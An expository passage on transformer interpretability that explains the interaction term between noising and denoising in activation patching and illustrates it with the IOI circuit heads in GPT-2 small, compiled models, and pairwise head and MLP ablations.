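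In a lookup task, combining parts of two runs can produce an answer that neither run gives on its own. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studied this in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. The first run looked up C, which led to D. The second looked up A, which led to B, but its prompt also said that C led to E. The researchers inserted an attention head's pattern from the first run into the second. The head should then select the record for C but read its value from the second prompt, and the model did answer E in 77.8% of cases. When they inserted the head's whole output, which combines the first run's pattern and values, the model answered D in 80.9% of cases. A second model, Ouro, gave similar results. Producing D therefore requires both the first run's pattern, which selects the record, and its values, which supply the record's content.

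### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a component that writes to the residual stream, the interaction is

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, or how far the later layers are from linear. The size of the interaction is therefore at most the product of the sizes of the two changes and the greatest curvature in the region. Halving both changes reduces this limit to at most a quarter of its original value.

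The interaction is zero if either the component or the rest of the stream does not change between the prompts, or if their effects on the output add. Their effects always add when the later layers are linear in the region between the runs. For instance, two writes to the stream cannot interact in a model without MLPs if attention and normalisation are frozen.

Effects also tend to add in transformers that researchers compile from short programs to test interpretability methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 compiled models. Each variable in such a model has its own orthogonal subspace, and a component reads only the variables it needs. In trained models, directions overlap and many components read the same information, so a method that performs well on compiled models may fail on trained ones.

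In trained models, the similarity of the two prompts made a large difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by noising and by denoising and compared the rankings:

| Task and change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changes number | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
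| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year, the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Similar prompts thus make the choice between noising and denoising less important, but they can also hide the mechanism. The IOI prompt still repeats a name after the names are swapped, so the components that detect repetition behave much the same on both prompts. All four induction heads ranked outside the top 26 under noising with this swap, but one of the heads ranked second when the prompt was given three new names. A small interaction may therefore mean only that the comparison left out part of the computation.

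### Heads that matter through other heads

The IOI circuit shows how far the two measurements can differ for a single head. The table gives average changes in the logit difference, with three-name prompts as the reference.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (denoising) | Interaction | Measured by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
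| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads. When the rest of the model processes the three-name prompt, restoring only this head's output raises the logit difference by 2.575. But corrupting it on the original prompt lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth. Noising makes head 9.6 look harmful, although it copies the right name.

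The earlier heads show the opposite pattern. Head 3.0 ranks fifth by noising and 63rd by denoising, and head 4.11 ranks seventh and 62nd. These heads help to detect the repeated name, but the three-name prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one early head's output still leaves the other heads without the input they depend on. An analyst who used only denoising would conclude that the early heads' outputs had no effect.

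The pure QK effect in the worked example has the same limitation. It multiplies the change in attention by the values from the reference run. If those values are all equal, the effect is zero, even if the change in attention matters a great deal once the values differ. Early features that act by changing where later heads attend are therefore especially likely to have most of their effect in the interaction.

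The pure effect also varied widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, its standard deviation was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Interaction as information

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. A large interaction indicates that a component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components, and its sign can be a clue to the component's role. In the IOI circuit, the name movers had negative interactions, while the S-inhibition heads and all the earlier heads had positive ones. Ranking by pure effects alone would have removed nearly all of those earlier heads from the circuit.

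Measuring one head's interaction does not show which other heads it interacts with, so the researchers ablated pairs of heads and measured how much each head's effect changed once the other was ablated. For all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier circuit head, ablating both had less effect than the sum of ablating each alone. The difference was largest for heads 8.6 and 5.5. Ablating 5.5 alone lowered the logit difference by 1.08, but with 8.6 also ablated it lowered it by only about 0.58. These results fit the path-patching account, in which the early heads act through the S-inhibition heads.

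Components can also compensate for each other. When GPT-2 small had to choose a later year, ablating its second MLP lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating its third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Scoring early components one at a time would therefore understate the pair's combined effect.

These pairwise results also show how the single-head scores could be misread. The effects of three backup name movers hardly changed after the researchers ablated the main name movers, although their negative interactions could suggest that they replace those heads. The early heads and the negative name movers both had positive interactions, but for different reasons. When the S-inhibition heads were missing, the early heads lost influence because their route to the output was gone, while the negative name movers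 did less harm.

Interactions between groups of heads can reverse the sign of a group's effect. Ablating the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. As a result, ablating every head in the model lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone.

Adding an interaction for every pair, triple and larger group of heads would make the parts sum exactly to the joint effect, but the circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million such groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret their results because earlier work had identified the heads' roles by ablating groups of them. They expect interactions to be harder to interpret when a function is spread over many components, which is likely to be common among sparse features.

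Dividing the interaction equally between the routes still gives a single figure for each. In the worked example, these are 0.6 for QK and 1.3 for OV, totalling 1.9. Each figure is the average of the noising and denoising results, so neither predicts what a particular intervention would do. Reporting 0.3 for QK alone, 1.0 for OV alone and 0.6 for the interaction lets a reader recover both results.
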